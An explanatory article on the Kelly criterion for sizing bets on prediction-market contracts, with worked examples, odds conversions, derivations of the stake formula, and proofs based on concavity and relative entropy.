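# The Kelly criterion for a bettor who disagrees with a market price

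## The bet, the price and the logarithm of wealth

The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much of one's money to bet when the odds are favourable. It gives the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956, and gamblers and investors have since applied it to blackjack, sports betting and the stock market.

A prediction market is a simple setting for the formula. People there trade contracts on whether some event will happen, such as a cut in interest rates before the end of the year. Suppose a contract costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the cut comes. A bettor with $1,000 thinks the probability of a cut is 0.55, so the contract looks cheap. Buying some contracts seems sensible, but it is much less obvious whether to spend $50, $250 or the whole $1,000.

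### The contract and its price

A YES contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, while a NO contract pays $1 if the event does not happen. Either contract costs between $0.01 and $0.99 (American Institute for Boys and Men, 2026). US regulators call them event contracts, and sometimes binary options, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's notice *Prediction Markets* (2026) describes as options that pay either a fixed amount or zero.

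The exchange takes neither side of a trade. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) explains that every contract needs a buyer and a seller, whose trading sets the price. A gambling company, by contrast, typically controls its own odds, a difference that the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) stresses. The same document puts 2025 trading on the prediction markets the CFTC supervises at more than $25 billion.

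A YES contract costs m dollars. One YES and one NO together pay $1 whatever happens, so without fees or a gap between buying and selling prices, the NO contract costs 1 − m dollars, or $0.60 in the example. If the pair cost $0.97, anyone could buy both for a certain profit of $0.03, and the buying would push the prices back up.

The bettor's belief, p, is the probability the bettor assigns to the event. The belief, the price and the true frequency π, the rate at which such events happen, can all differ. The American Institute for Boys and Men treats the price as the probability of the event. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, calls this interpretation popular but incorrect. The disagreement doesn't affect the arithmetic for a single bettor, who treats the price only as the cost of the contract and acts on p = 0.55.

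The stake, f, is the fraction of current wealth that the bettor spends on contracts. Meister points out that the buyer pays the full price at the start and the exchange holds the money until the event resolves, so the price is also the most a buyer can lose on a contract. Without borrowing, f therefore lies between 0 and 1. The last quantity is the net odds, b, which is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins:

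b = (1 − m)/m

At a price of $0.40, the net odds are b = 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. A bettor who stakes $100 of the $1,000 (f = 0.1) gets 250 contracts. If the cut comes, the contracts pay $250, a profit of $150, and wealth rises to $1,150. If it does not come, $900 remains. In general, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f.

### Prices and bookmakers' odds

Much of the writing on the Kelly criterion comes from gambling and uses odds where a prediction market uses prices. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives the formula for converting odds b to a price m, which is m = 1/(1 + b).

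British fractional odds are b written as a fraction. Decimal odds are the return per unit staked, including the stake, so they equal 1/m. American odds with a plus sign give the profit on a $100 stake, and those with a minus sign give the stake needed for a $100 profit. Topend Sports' *Free Odds Converter* lists the formulas for converting each format to an implied probability, which equals the price of a contract paying one unit.

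| Price m | Net odds b | Fractional | Decimal | American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 9/1 | 10.00 | +900 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 3/2 | 2.50 | +150 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1/1 | 2.00 | +100 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 2/3 | 1.67 | −150 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 1.25 | −400 |

TNT Sports used the odds in the first row to explain a bet on Argentina to win the 2026 World Cup. At those odds, a winning £20 bet returns £200, of which £180 is profit. A trader would describe the same bet as buying 200 claims on £1 at ten pence each.

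Bookmakers build a margin into their odds, so the implied prices of the two sides add up to more than 1. If a bookmaker offers 10/11 on each of two evenly matched players, each side has an implied price of 11/21, about 0.524, and the two add up to about 1.048. The conversion still gives the right price m for the side the bettor wants, but the other side costs more than 1 − m.

The letters p and q mean different things in different papers, so a reader who goes to the originals should check how each one defines them. Meister uses p for the market price and q for the belief. Beygelzimer and colleagues use p for the belief and q for the number of shares. Kelly uses p for the chance of an error and q for the chance of being right, and other authors write q for 1 − p. Confusing these definitions can reverse a decision. Meister's formula for the stake amounts to (q − p)/(1 − p). Someone who used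 their belief of 0.55 as p and the price of 0.40 as q would get minus one third, and would conclude that a contract they think is underpriced is not worth buying. Below, p is always the belief and m is always the price.

### Why expected wealth is a poor guide

The natural first idea is to choose the stake with the highest expected wealth, the average over the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the example each contract costs $0.40 and is worth $0.55 on average by the bettor's lights, an expected profit of 37.5 cents per dollar staked. Expected wealth is then

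$1,000 × (1 + 0.375f)

This rises linearly with f, so it is highest at f = 1. The bettor should stake all $1,000, which gives an expected wealth of $1,375 and a 45% chance of having nothing.

The size of the advantage doesn't change this answer. With a belief of 0.41, the expected profit is only 2.5 cents per dollar, but the line still rises and the best stake is still everything. Maximizing expected profit is therefore not much use for deciding how much to bet.

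Repeating the bet increases the risk of ruin. Suppose the bettor finds ten such contracts in a row, on unrelated events, and stakes everything each time. Expected wealth after the tenth is about $24,000, but this average comes entirely from the case in which all ten bets win, which has a probability of about 1 in 395 and leaves the bettor with roughly $9.5 million. In every other case the bettor is broke. Edward Thorp, a mathematician who used Kelly's formula in casinos, shows in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) that in a favourable coin-tossing game the probability of ruin after n all-in bets is 1 − pⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. He also considers the opposite policy of minimising the probability of ruin. In that game, this means making the smallest permitted bet every time, which also minimises the expected gain.

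Kelly came to the same difficulty from communication theory. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, and gave it meaning by proving that suitable encoding could send messages at that rate with almost no errors. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) looked for a meaning that didn't depend on encoding. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets on them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money.

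If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything on each game and will double the money every time. Kelly compared this, at one game a week, to an investment paying 100 per cent interest per week. He then considered a noisy wire, which sometimes reports the wrong winner. Betting everything still gives the highest expected capital. If the wire is right 60% of the time, expected capital grows by a factor of 1.2 per game and reaches about 38 times the starting sum after twenty games, but the gambler has only about 1 chance in 27,000 of still having any money. Kelly wrote that the high expectation "would be little comfort", since a gambler who continues this way indefinitely goes broke with probability one.

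His alternative was to bet a fixed fraction f of current capital each time. After W wins and L losses at even money, the starting capital has been multiplied W times by 1 + f and L times by 1 − f. As long as f is below 1, the product never reaches zero. Kelly then looked for the fraction that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. For the wire that is right 60% of the time, that fraction is 20%. He found that the growth rate at the best fraction equals Shannon's rate of transmission. Shannon's rate therefore had a meaning even without any encoding, as the fastest rate at which a gambler could compound money using the information on the wire.

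### Why the logarithm

Each bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by some factor, so wealth after a series of bets is the starting wealth times the product of these factors. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

Multiplying wealth by a given factor always changes its logarithm by the same amount. With natural logarithms, going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds 0.693, and so does going from $2,000 to $4,000. Halving subtracts 0.693, so a doubling and a halving return both the logarithm and the bettor's wealth to where they started.

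Changes in the logarithm of wealth also add up over time. A bettor whose wealth rises 50% and then falls 50% has lost a quarter of it. The logarithm changes by +0.405 and then by −0.693, for a total of −0.288, which is the logarithm of 0.75.

The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a total loss counts as minus infinity, and no finite gain can make up for even a small chance of it. A bettor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth therefore never bets everything unless certain of winning.

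The logarithm also penalises large stakes that are well below the whole bankroll. If the bettor with $1,000 stakes $500 on the $0.40 contract, a win brings wealth to $1,750 and a loss leaves $500. Expected wealth rises by $187.50, but the expected logarithm falls by about 0.004, so the bet is slightly worse than not betting on that measure. If the bettor stakes half the bankroll each time, one win and one loss, in either order, turn $1,000 into $875.

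Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by its logarithm in 1738, long before Kelly. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, he argued that the satisfaction from a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns. Adding up such gains produces a logarithmic curve. Bernoulli was trying to explain why nobody would pay much for a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payout, now known as the St. Petersburg paradox. He calculated that the game was worth about six ducats to someone who owned a thousand. He also showed that even a fair bet leaves a player worse off on this scale. A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 at even money on a fair coin ends up with a prospect worth less than 87 ducats. Bernoulli considered anyone who risks an entire fortune a simpleton, however large the possible gain.

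Kelly arrived at the same function but rejected any justification based on how much the gambler enjoys money. He used the logarithm because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it. Over many bets, the average logarithm per bet approaches its expected value. Kelly also described a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and who may not reinvest his winnings. The reason for using the logarithm doesn't apply to him, because his gains add instead of multiplying, so he should stake the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected return. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, credits Kelly's results, and the more general ones that Leo Breiman proved a few years later, with clearly setting the logarithm apart from other utility functions as a guide to investment, though whether maximizing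 its expected value is the right goal remains in dispute.

### The rule

For a bettor who does adopt the goal, and whose belief p is above the price m, the Kelly stake is

f* = (p − m)/(1 − m)

The numerator is the bettor's advantage per contract, and the denominator is the profit on a contract that wins, which is also the advantage the bettor would have if the event were certain. The stake is therefore the bettor's advantage as a share of the largest possible advantage. A bettor whose belief equals the price stakes nothing, and a bettor whose belief is 1 stakes everything, as Kelly's gambler did while the wire was free of noise. At a price of $0.50, a belief of 0.60 gives a stake of 20%, the same as for the noisy wire.

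In the example, f* is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. The bettor spends $250 on 625 contracts and keeps $750 in cash. If the cut comes, wealth rises to $1,375. The claim that $250 is better than every other amount still needs proof.

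## Deriving the stake when the belief is above the price

A winning bet multiplies wealth by 1 + bf and a losing one by 1 − f. Since b = (1 − m)/m, a bettor who starts with w dollars ends with w(1 + f(1 − m)/m) if the event happens and w(1 − f) if it doesn't. The bettor gives these outcomes probabilities p and 1 − p, so expected log wealth after the bet is ln w + G(f), where

G(f) = p ln(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

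G is the growth rate, the expected change in log wealth per bet. Starting wealth appears only in ln w, which doesn't depend on f, so the best fraction is the same for a bettor with $100 as for one with $1 million.

### Solving for the stake

The best stake is where the slope of G is zero. Differentiating with respect to f gives

G′(f) = p(1 − m)/(m + f(1 − m)) − (1 − p)/(1 − f)

The first term is the gain in expected log wealth from staking slightly more if the bet wins, weighted by the chance of winning, and the second is the loss if it loses, weighted by the chance of losing. At a stake of zero the slope is (p − m)/m, the expected profit per dollar staked. With a belief of 0.55 and a price of $0.40 this is 0.375, so the first dollar is worth betting.

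As the stake grows, a further dollar of winnings matters less because it adds to a larger sum, and a further dollar of losses matters more because it comes out of a smaller one. At a stake of 10% in the example, the gain term is 0.72 and the cost term is 0.50, so the bettor should stake more. At 50% they are 0.47 and 0.90, so the bettor should stake much less. At 25% both are 0.60, so 25% is the Kelly stake.

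To get the general answer, set the two terms equal and multiply out the denominators:

p(1 − m)(1 − f) = (1 − p)(m + f(1 − m))

Then move everything containing f to the right:

p(1 − m) − m(1 − p) = f(1 − m)(p + 1 − p)

The left side simplifies to p − m and the last bracket on the right is 1, which leaves

f* = (p − m)/(1 − m)

This point is the maximum, since G is concave and its slope only falls as f rises.

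The derivation assumes that m stays the same however much the bettor buys. This is reasonable for $250 in a busy market, but a large order uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on long sequences of betting decisions, notes that the professional gambler Bill Benter modified his Kelly stakes partly because his own bets affected the market.

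### The same rule in odds

Gamblers usually write the rule with the net odds b. Thorp gives it as

f* = (bp − (1 − p))/b

The numerator is the expected profit per dollar staked, and people often remember the formula as "edge over odds". In the example it is 0.375/1.5, or 25%. Substituting b = (1 − m)/m shows that the two formulas agree. The numerator becomes (p − m)/m and the denominator becomes (1 − m)/m, so the m's cancel to leave (p − m)/(1 − m).

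Other versions are rearrangements of this one. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, writes p − (1 − p)/b. Meister converts the belief and the price to odds, p/(1 − p) and m/(1 − m), and divides their difference by 1 + p/(1 − p). Thorp also gives a more general formula, the expected profit divided by ab, for bets in which the loser pays a dollars per dollar staked. Here a is 1 because a contract buyer can lose only the price.

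At even money b is 1 and the formula reduces to 2p − 1, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Kelly found this without solving for a zero slope, by using the fact that a weighted sum of logarithms is largest when a fixed total is divided in proportion to the weights. The two possible final wealths, as multiples of the starting sum, are 1 + f and 1 − f, which always add up to 2. The winning outcome has weight p, so its share is 2p. Therefore 1 + f = 2p, and f = 2p − 1.

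At even money, the Kelly fraction 2p − 1 is also the expected profit per dollar bet, which made the rule convenient for blackjack. A player with a 2% advantage bets 2% of current capital. In practice, Thorp generally recommends somewhat less, partly because a card counter has to make some unfavourable bets while waiting for good cards.

### Final wealth and expected growth

Putting f* back into the two expressions for wealth gives a simple result, which Beygelzimer and colleagues derive for every bettor in their model of a prediction market. If the event happens, wealth changes by the factor

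1 + f*(1 − m)/m = p/m

and if it doesn't, by the factor

1 − f* = (1 − p)/(1 − m)

Whichever outcome occurs, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability the bettor gave that outcome, divided by the price of a contract on it. In the running example, the ratios are 0.55/0.40 = 1.375 and 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so the bettor's $1,000 becomes $1,375 or $750.

The bettor can use these ratios to track wealth over a series of bets without working out each stake. Suppose the bettor wins the first bet, then buys contracts at $0.20 on an event they believe has a probability of 0.30. If the second event doesn't happen, their wealth is $1,000 × 1.375 × 0.70/0.80, or about $1,203.

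The expected growth rate at the Kelly stake is the average of the logarithms of the two ratios:

G(f*) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)) = D(p‖m)

D(p‖m) is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the belief lies from the price. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. For a belief of 0.55 and a price of 0.40, it is

0.55 × 0.318 − 0.45 × 0.288 ≈ 0.046

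The bettor values this bet as much as a certain increase in wealth from $1,000 to about $1,047. Expected wealth is higher, at about $1,094, but taking the logarithm discounts it for risk. At growth of 0.046 per bet, log wealth would rise by the logarithm of 2, on average, over about 15 such bets.

A smaller disagreement with the price is worth much less, because D(p‖m) is roughly proportional to the square of the gap:

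D(p‖m) ≈ (p − m)²/(2m(1 − m))

Lowering the belief to 0.475 halves the gap in the example and cuts expected growth to about a quarter of its value, from 0.046 to 0.012. Thorp's example of a coin that wins 53% of the time at even money has a gap of only 0.03. The Kelly stake is 6%, growth is 0.0018 per toss, and Thorp puts the expected time to double the bankroll at about 385 tosses.

At even money, the relative entropy is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2. This is Kelly's result about Shannon's rate of transmission, except that Kelly used base-2 logarithms and so measured growth in bits. For the wire that is right 60% of the time, growth per game is 0.020 in natural logarithms, or 0.029 bits.

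*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in forecasting tournaments, connects the same expression to the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Since a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the bettor's probability to the market's, the change in log wealth is the bettor's score minus the score of the price. If the interest rate cut happens, the scores are ln 0.55 for the bettor and ln 0.40 for the price, and the difference is the 0.318 calculated above.

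This is the growth the bettor expects under their own belief p. Because D(p‖m) is positive whenever p differs from m, anyone who disagrees with a price expects to gain from betting against it, however poor their judgment. The general formula in *KellyBench* subtracts a second relative entropy, which measures how far the belief is from the true frequency and is zero only when the two are equal.

### What the stake is proportional to

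The Kelly stake is proportional to the bettor's wealth and, when the price is fixed, to the gap between belief and price. People often describe Kelly betting as proportional, and they may mean either relationship.

The stake is proportional to wealth, so a bettor with $10,000 buys 6,250 contracts where a bettor with $1,000 buys 625. Exact proportionality requires money and contracts that can be divided without limit, which Thorp assumes. The assumption fails with small sums. If an exchange sells only whole contracts, a bettor with $1 can't stake 25 cents on a $0.40 contract and has to choose between staking 40% and nothing. Staking 40% is better, with expected growth of 0.029. Thorp argues that the theory remains a useful approximation if the smallest possible bet is small compared with the bettor's capital.

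Beuoy extends the rule to bettors who already own contracts and finds that they should add the current market value of those contracts to their cash and bet in proportion to the total. Suppose the price in the example rises from $0.40 to $0.50 before the event resolves, while the bettor's belief stays at 0.55. The bettor has $750 in cash and 625 contracts now worth $312.50, for a total of $1,062.50. The Kelly stake at the new price is 0.05/0.50, or 10% of the total, which buys about 212 contracts. The bettor should therefore sell about two thirds of the position, even though they still think the contracts are underpriced.

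At a fixed price, the stake is proportional to the gap between belief and price. At $0.40, each percentage point of belief above the price adds 1.67% of wealth to the stake. A belief of 0.55 gives a stake of 25%, and a belief of 0.70, which is twice as far from the price, gives 50%.

The same gap between belief and price leads to very different stakes at different prices. The table shows the stakes for a bettor with $1,000 whose belief is always 0.05 above the price.

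| Price m | Belief p | Kelly stake | YES contracts | Wealth if it happens | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.3% | 1,053 | $2,000 | $947 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 5.6% | 556 | $1,500 | $944 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 10% | 200 | $1,100 | $900 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 50% | 556 | $1,056 | $500 |

The bettor stakes half their wealth to gain only $56 because they think a loss is half as likely as the price implies. A price of 0.90 implies a 10% chance that the event won't happen, while the bettor thinks the chance is 5%. The bettor keeps a fraction (1 − p)/(1 − m) of their wealth in cash, which is the ratio of these two chances and equals one half here. At a price of 0.05, the bettor puts the chance of losing at 90% and the price implies 95%. These are almost the same, so the bettor keeps nearly all their wealth in cash.

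The number of contracts is often a better measure of the size of a position than the money spent. Dividing the stake by the price gives the number of contracts per dollar of wealth:

f*/m = (p − m)/(m(1 − m))

In the example this is 0.15/0.24 = 0.625, or 625 contracts for a bankroll of $1,000. Wolfers and Zitzewitz derive this formula in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) for traders who maximise expected log wealth. The denominator is the variance of the contract's payout if the price is the true probability. It is largest at a price of 0.50, so a given gap between belief and price leads to the fewest contracts there.

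Counting contracts also removes the asymmetry between cheap and expensive ones. Swapping m and 1 − m leaves the denominator unchanged, so the table has 556 contracts at both 0.10 and 0.90. For the same reason, the formula treats YES and NO alike. A bettor whose belief is 0.05 below the price buys the same number of NO contracts as the YES contracts they would buy if their belief were 0.05 above it. The formula shows the NO contracts as a negative number.

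The relation between belief and position is a straight line because the utility function is logarithmic. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared several utility functions at a price of $0.33, only the logarithm gave an exactly straight line. Most of the others gave a nearly straight line for beliefs within 10 to 20 percentage points of the price. The exception was maximising expected wealth, which leads a trader to stake everything whenever belief and price differ.

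### Why Kelly's gambler ignores the odds

Kelly's own solution for general odds looks different from the formula above. His gambler bets his entire bankroll every time, staking a share on each outcome equal to its probability. Kelly pointed out that such a gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets". This is odd because the stake (p − m)/(1 − m) depends on the price m.

To see why Kelly is right, suppose a bettor spends a fraction a of wealth on YES contracts and the remaining 1 − a on NO contracts. Final wealth is a/m times the starting sum if the event happens and (1 − a)/(1 − m) times the starting sum if it doesn't. The growth rate is

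p ln a + (1 − p) ln(1 − a) − p ln m − (1 − p) ln(1 − m)

The price appears only in the last two terms, which do not depend on a. The slope, p/a − (1 − p)/(1 − a), is zero at a = p, so the bettor should spend p on YES and 1 − p on NO, whatever the price.

With $1,000 and a belief of 0.55, this means spending $550 on YES contracts at $0.40 and $450 on NO contracts at $0.60. The bettor gets 1,375 YES contracts and 750 NO contracts, and ends with $1,375 if YES wins or $750 if NO wins. These are the same amounts as before, because 750 of the YES contracts pair up with the 750 NO contracts. Each pair is always worth $1, so the pairs are equivalent to $750 in cash. The other 625 YES contracts cost $250, which is the Kelly stake.

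*Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions* (Long, 2026) uses the same idea in the opposite direction and treats cash as a bet on every outcome. The $750 in cash is equivalent to $300 of YES contracts and $450 of NO contracts. The bettor wants a total of $550 on YES and already has $300 through the cash, so the explicit bet is the remaining $250.

Some exchanges let traders convert between cash and pairs of Yes and No positions. Polymarket's *Manage Positions* explains how to merge one YES token and one NO token into one unit of pUSD, the exchange's collateral, and how to split one unit back into a pair. According to Kalshi's *Collateral return*, the exchange always nets Yes and No positions in the same market and makes the guaranteed payout available immediately. A bettor who tried to follow Kelly's version on Kalshi would soon have the $750 back in cash.

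The stake depends on the price, even though the split of the money does not. If YES costs $0.30 and NO costs $0.70, the bettor again spends $550 on YES and $450 on NO, which buys about 1,833 YES contracts and 643 NO contracts. The pairs are worth $643, and the unmatched YES contracts cost $357. That is about 35.7% of the $1,000 bankroll, which agrees with the formula's 0.25/0.70.

Kelly's version extends easily to events with more than two outcomes. Suppose three candidates have prices of $0.40, $0.35 and $0.25, and the bettor gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The bettor splits a $1,000 bankroll into stakes of $500, $300 and $200, and ends with $1,250, $857 or $800, depending on who wins. The ratio of final to starting bankroll is again belief over price. A complete set of three contracts is equivalent to $1, so the bettor could get the same result by keeping $800 in cash and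 buying 450 contracts on the first candidate and 57 on the second. The bettor thinks the second contract is overpriced, but buys it as part of a bet against the third, which is overpriced by more in relative terms. Kelly noticed that his gambler might make bets with a negative expected gain, which a traditional gambler would never do.

The equivalence holds only when a YES contract and a NO contract together cost exactly $1. Kelly also considered racetracks that keep part of the money, where bets that cancel out lose money. Suppose YES still costs $0.40 but NO costs $0.63. Spending $550 on YES and $450 on NO now leaves the bettor with $1,375 if YES wins or about $714 if NO wins, while keeping $750 in cash and spending $250 on YES leaves $1,375 or $750. Kelly's gambler therefore has to hold back cash and can no longer ignore the odds. When only one outcome is worth a bet, Kelly's formula for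 the racetrack reduces to (p − m)/(1 − m), where m is the price of that outcome alone.

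## Why concavity gives a single best stake

Setting the slope of the growth rate G to zero gave the stake f* = (p − m)/(1 − m). This is the single best stake because G is concave, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Without concavity, a point with zero slope could be the bottom of a valley or one of several peaks.

In the running example, with a belief of 0.55 and a price of $0.40, stakes of 10% and 40% both give expected growth of about 0.029. A stake of 25% is halfway between them, so by concavity its growth must be at least as high as their average, and it is 0.046.

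### The slope reaches zero only once

G is a weighted sum of ln(1 + f(1 − m)/m) and ln(1 − f). Each is the logarithm of a linear function of f. The logarithm is concave, and it stays concave with a linear function inside it. Adding concave functions with positive weights gives another concave function, so G is concave. The second derivative confirms this:

G″(f) = −p(1 − m)²/(m + f(1 − m))² − (1 − p)/(1 − f)²

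If p is strictly between 0 and 1, both terms are negative at every permitted stake. The slope therefore falls as f rises and can equal zero at most once. Thorp uses the same argument for even-money bets.

We still have to show that a maximum exists. Wealth has to stay positive in both outcomes, so f must lie between −m/(1 − m) and 1, or between −2/3 and 1 in the example. A negative stake means selling YES contracts, which has the same effect as buying NO. The bettor is left with almost nothing near f = 1 if the event doesn't happen, and near the lower limit if it does. In each case the logarithm of wealth for that outcome falls without limit, so G goes to minus infinity at both ends. Since G is continuous, it has a highest point f* somewhere in between, where the slope must be zero.

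When a bettor is certain of the event (p = 1), the second term of G disappears and the first rises all the way to f = 1, so the bettor should stake everything. The derivation no longer applies, because the slope of G is never zero, but the formula still gives the right answer, (1 − m)/(1 − m) = 1. With a belief of 0.999 the derivation applies again, and at a market price of 0.40 a bettor with $1,000 keeps $1.67 in cash.

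Expected wealth is linear in f, so it has no such peak, and maximising it meant staking everything. If the belief equals the price, the slope is zero and all stakes are equally good. A linear function is concave by the definition above but not strictly concave, and only strict concavity guarantees a single best stake.

### A proof without calculus

The second proof looks at final wealth instead of the stake. Write W(yes) and W(no) for final wealth in the two outcomes, as multiples of starting wealth. Every stake satisfies the budget

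m·W(yes) + (1 − m)·W(no) = 1

This holds because a dollar paid only if the event happens costs m, and a dollar paid only if it doesn't costs 1 − m. In the example, 0.40 × 1.375 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.

Jensen's inequality states that for a concave function, the average of the function's values is never more than its value at the average. Apply it to the logarithms of m·W(yes)/p and (1 − m)·W(no)/(1 − p), with weights p and 1 − p:

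p ln(m·W(yes)/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − m)·W(no)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(m·W(yes) + (1 − m)·W(no)) = ln 1 = 0

Moving the terms with p and m to the right gives

p ln W(yes) + (1 − p) ln W(no) ≤ D(p‖m)

No stake can therefore give expected growth above D(p‖m), the relative entropy of the belief with respect to the price. Jensen's inequality becomes an equality only if the two ratios inside the logarithms are equal. Their weighted average is 1, so each must then equal 1, which gives the final wealths at the Kelly stake, W(yes) = p/m and W(no) = (1 − p)/(1 − m).

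Long proves the same inequality for any number of outcomes. Kelly also relied on it, but he attributed it to the "convexity of the logarithm", which a mathematician today would call concavity.

A variation on this proof gives the exact cost of choosing any other stake. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), a paper on measuring how well statistical models fit neural recordings, treats the position itself as a probability. For a single contract, let r = m·W(yes), which equals m + f(1 − m). Expected growth is then

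G(f) = D(p‖m) − D(p‖r)

The second relative entropy is zero only when r = p, so the best position is the one that matches the belief. Any other stake would be correct for a bettor whose belief was r. For example, staking half the bankroll on the $0.40 contract would suit a bettor with a belief of 0.70. For the bettor whose belief is 0.55, that stake reduces expected log growth by D(0.55‖0.70), or about 0.050, which is slightly more than the maximum growth of 0.046. This is why a $500 stake was slightly worse than no bet.

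### When the stake can't be negative

As Meister notes, traders on prediction markets can't sell contracts they don't own, which is why exchanges list a separate NO contract. For a bettor who considers only YES contracts, f can't go below zero. The best stake then satisfies two conditions:

G′(f) ≤ 0, and G′(f) = 0 if f is positive

If the best stake is positive, the slope there must be zero, because otherwise raising or lowering the stake would help. A stake of zero can only be increased, so it is the best stake if the slope there isn't positive. The slope at zero is (p − m)/m, so the bettor should buy some YES if p is above m and none otherwise.

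For a general function, these conditions might hold at a local peak that isn't the highest point. But a concave graph never rises above its tangent lines, so if no permitted small change in the stake helps, no large change will either.

Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, state the conditions for a portfolio of any number of assets, where they are known as the Kuhn–Tucker conditions. A portfolio is optimal exactly when, for every available asset, the ratio of the asset's return to the portfolio's return, averaged over the outcomes, is at most 1.

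In the example, a bettor who stakes 10% ends with 1.15 times the starting wealth if YES wins and 0.90 times if it loses. A dollar of YES contracts returns $2.50 or nothing, so the average of its return divided by final wealth is 0.55 × 2.50/1.15, or about 1.20. The same average for a dollar of cash is about 0.98, so the bettor should move money from cash into contracts. At a stake of 25%, both averages are exactly 1.

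Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) show in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* that if at least one of the many bets available to a bettor has a positive expected profit, the best portfolio has positive expected growth, so betting nothing is not optimal.

### Climbing the hill

Because G has a single peak, a bettor can find it without knowing the formula by starting at any permitted stake and moving uphill. One way is Newton's method, which uses the slope and second derivative to fit a parabola to the curve and then jumps to the top of the parabola. Starting from a stake of zero in the example, it gives 22.2%, then 25.01%, and then 25% to within a thousandth of a percentage point. The step size needs some care, because too long a step can land outside the permitted range, where wealth is negative and has no logarithm.

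Concavity is more useful when the bettor has several contracts on separate events, because there is usually no formula for the best stakes. The growth rate is still a weighted sum of logarithms of linear functions, so it is concave. Busseti and colleagues solve such problems with standard software for convex optimisation. When there are too many possible outcomes to list, they draw outcomes at random and adjust the bets after each draw, in steps that gradually shrink. They note that this method can be slow but always converges to the best growth rate.

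Concavity ensures that any local maximum is also the global maximum, but finding it can still take a lot of computation. N separate yes-or-no bets have 2ᴺ combinations of results, and Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, put the practical limit for direct calculation at about 24 bets, or nearly 17 million combinations. Calculations also become unstable when the stakes add up to almost the whole bankroll, because wealth in the worst case is then close to zero. For independent bets, Tepelyan and Lam rewrite expected log wealth as an integral that doesn't require listing the combinations, so they can solve problems with hundreds of bets.

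### One best final wealth, sometimes many ways to reach it

With more than one contract to choose from, several combinations of stakes can give the same maximum growth rate. Suppose two exchanges list the same YES contract at $0.40. The bettor in the example should spend $250 in total but can divide it between the exchanges in any way. Moving a dollar from one exchange to the other doesn't change the growth rate, so its graph has a flat ridge at the top instead of a single highest point.

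The optimal final wealth for each outcome is unique. If two optimal plans led to different final wealth, the bettor could put half the money into each and end up with the average of the two. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, this average would give a higher expected log wealth than either plan, so neither plan could have been optimal. *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (2026) gives this result for a family of utility functions that includes the logarithm, even when the bettor also limits the risk of large losses.

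The optimal stakes are also not unique for Kelly's gambler, who bets everything and ignores the odds, because he ends with the same wealth as a bettor who keeps cash. With a bookmaker's margin, the two no longer end with the same wealth, and a single event has only one optimal set of stakes. Tepelyan and Lam give the general conditions for unique stakes: no combination of bets may offer a chance of profit without any risk of loss, and no bet may duplicate a combination of the others.

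### What a small error costs

The second derivative at the Kelly stake shows how sharply the growth rate falls on either side. At f*, the expression m + f(1 − m) equals p and 1 − f equals (1 − p)/(1 − m), so

G″(f*) = −(1 − m)²/p − (1 − m)²/(1 − p) = −(1 − m)²/(p(1 − p))

The slope is zero at f*, so the first effect of a small error ε in the stake comes from this curvature. By Taylor's theorem, the loss of growth is half the size of the curvature times ε²:

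G(f*) − G(f* + ε) ≈ (1 − m)²ε²/(2p(1 − p))

In the example this is about 0.727ε². The table compares this estimate with the exact cost.

| Stake | Expected growth | Exact cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0385 | 0.0072 | 0.0073 |
| 20% | 0.0439 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 25% | 0.0457 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.0439 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 35% | 0.0382 | 0.0074 | 0.0073 |
| 50% | −0.0041 | 0.0498 | 0.0455 |

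Staking $200 or $300 instead of $250 loses only about 4% of the expected growth. For a bettor with $1,000, this is equivalent to a certain loss of about $1.90. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. This rule is less accurate for large errors, and large overbets do much more damage over a long series of bets.

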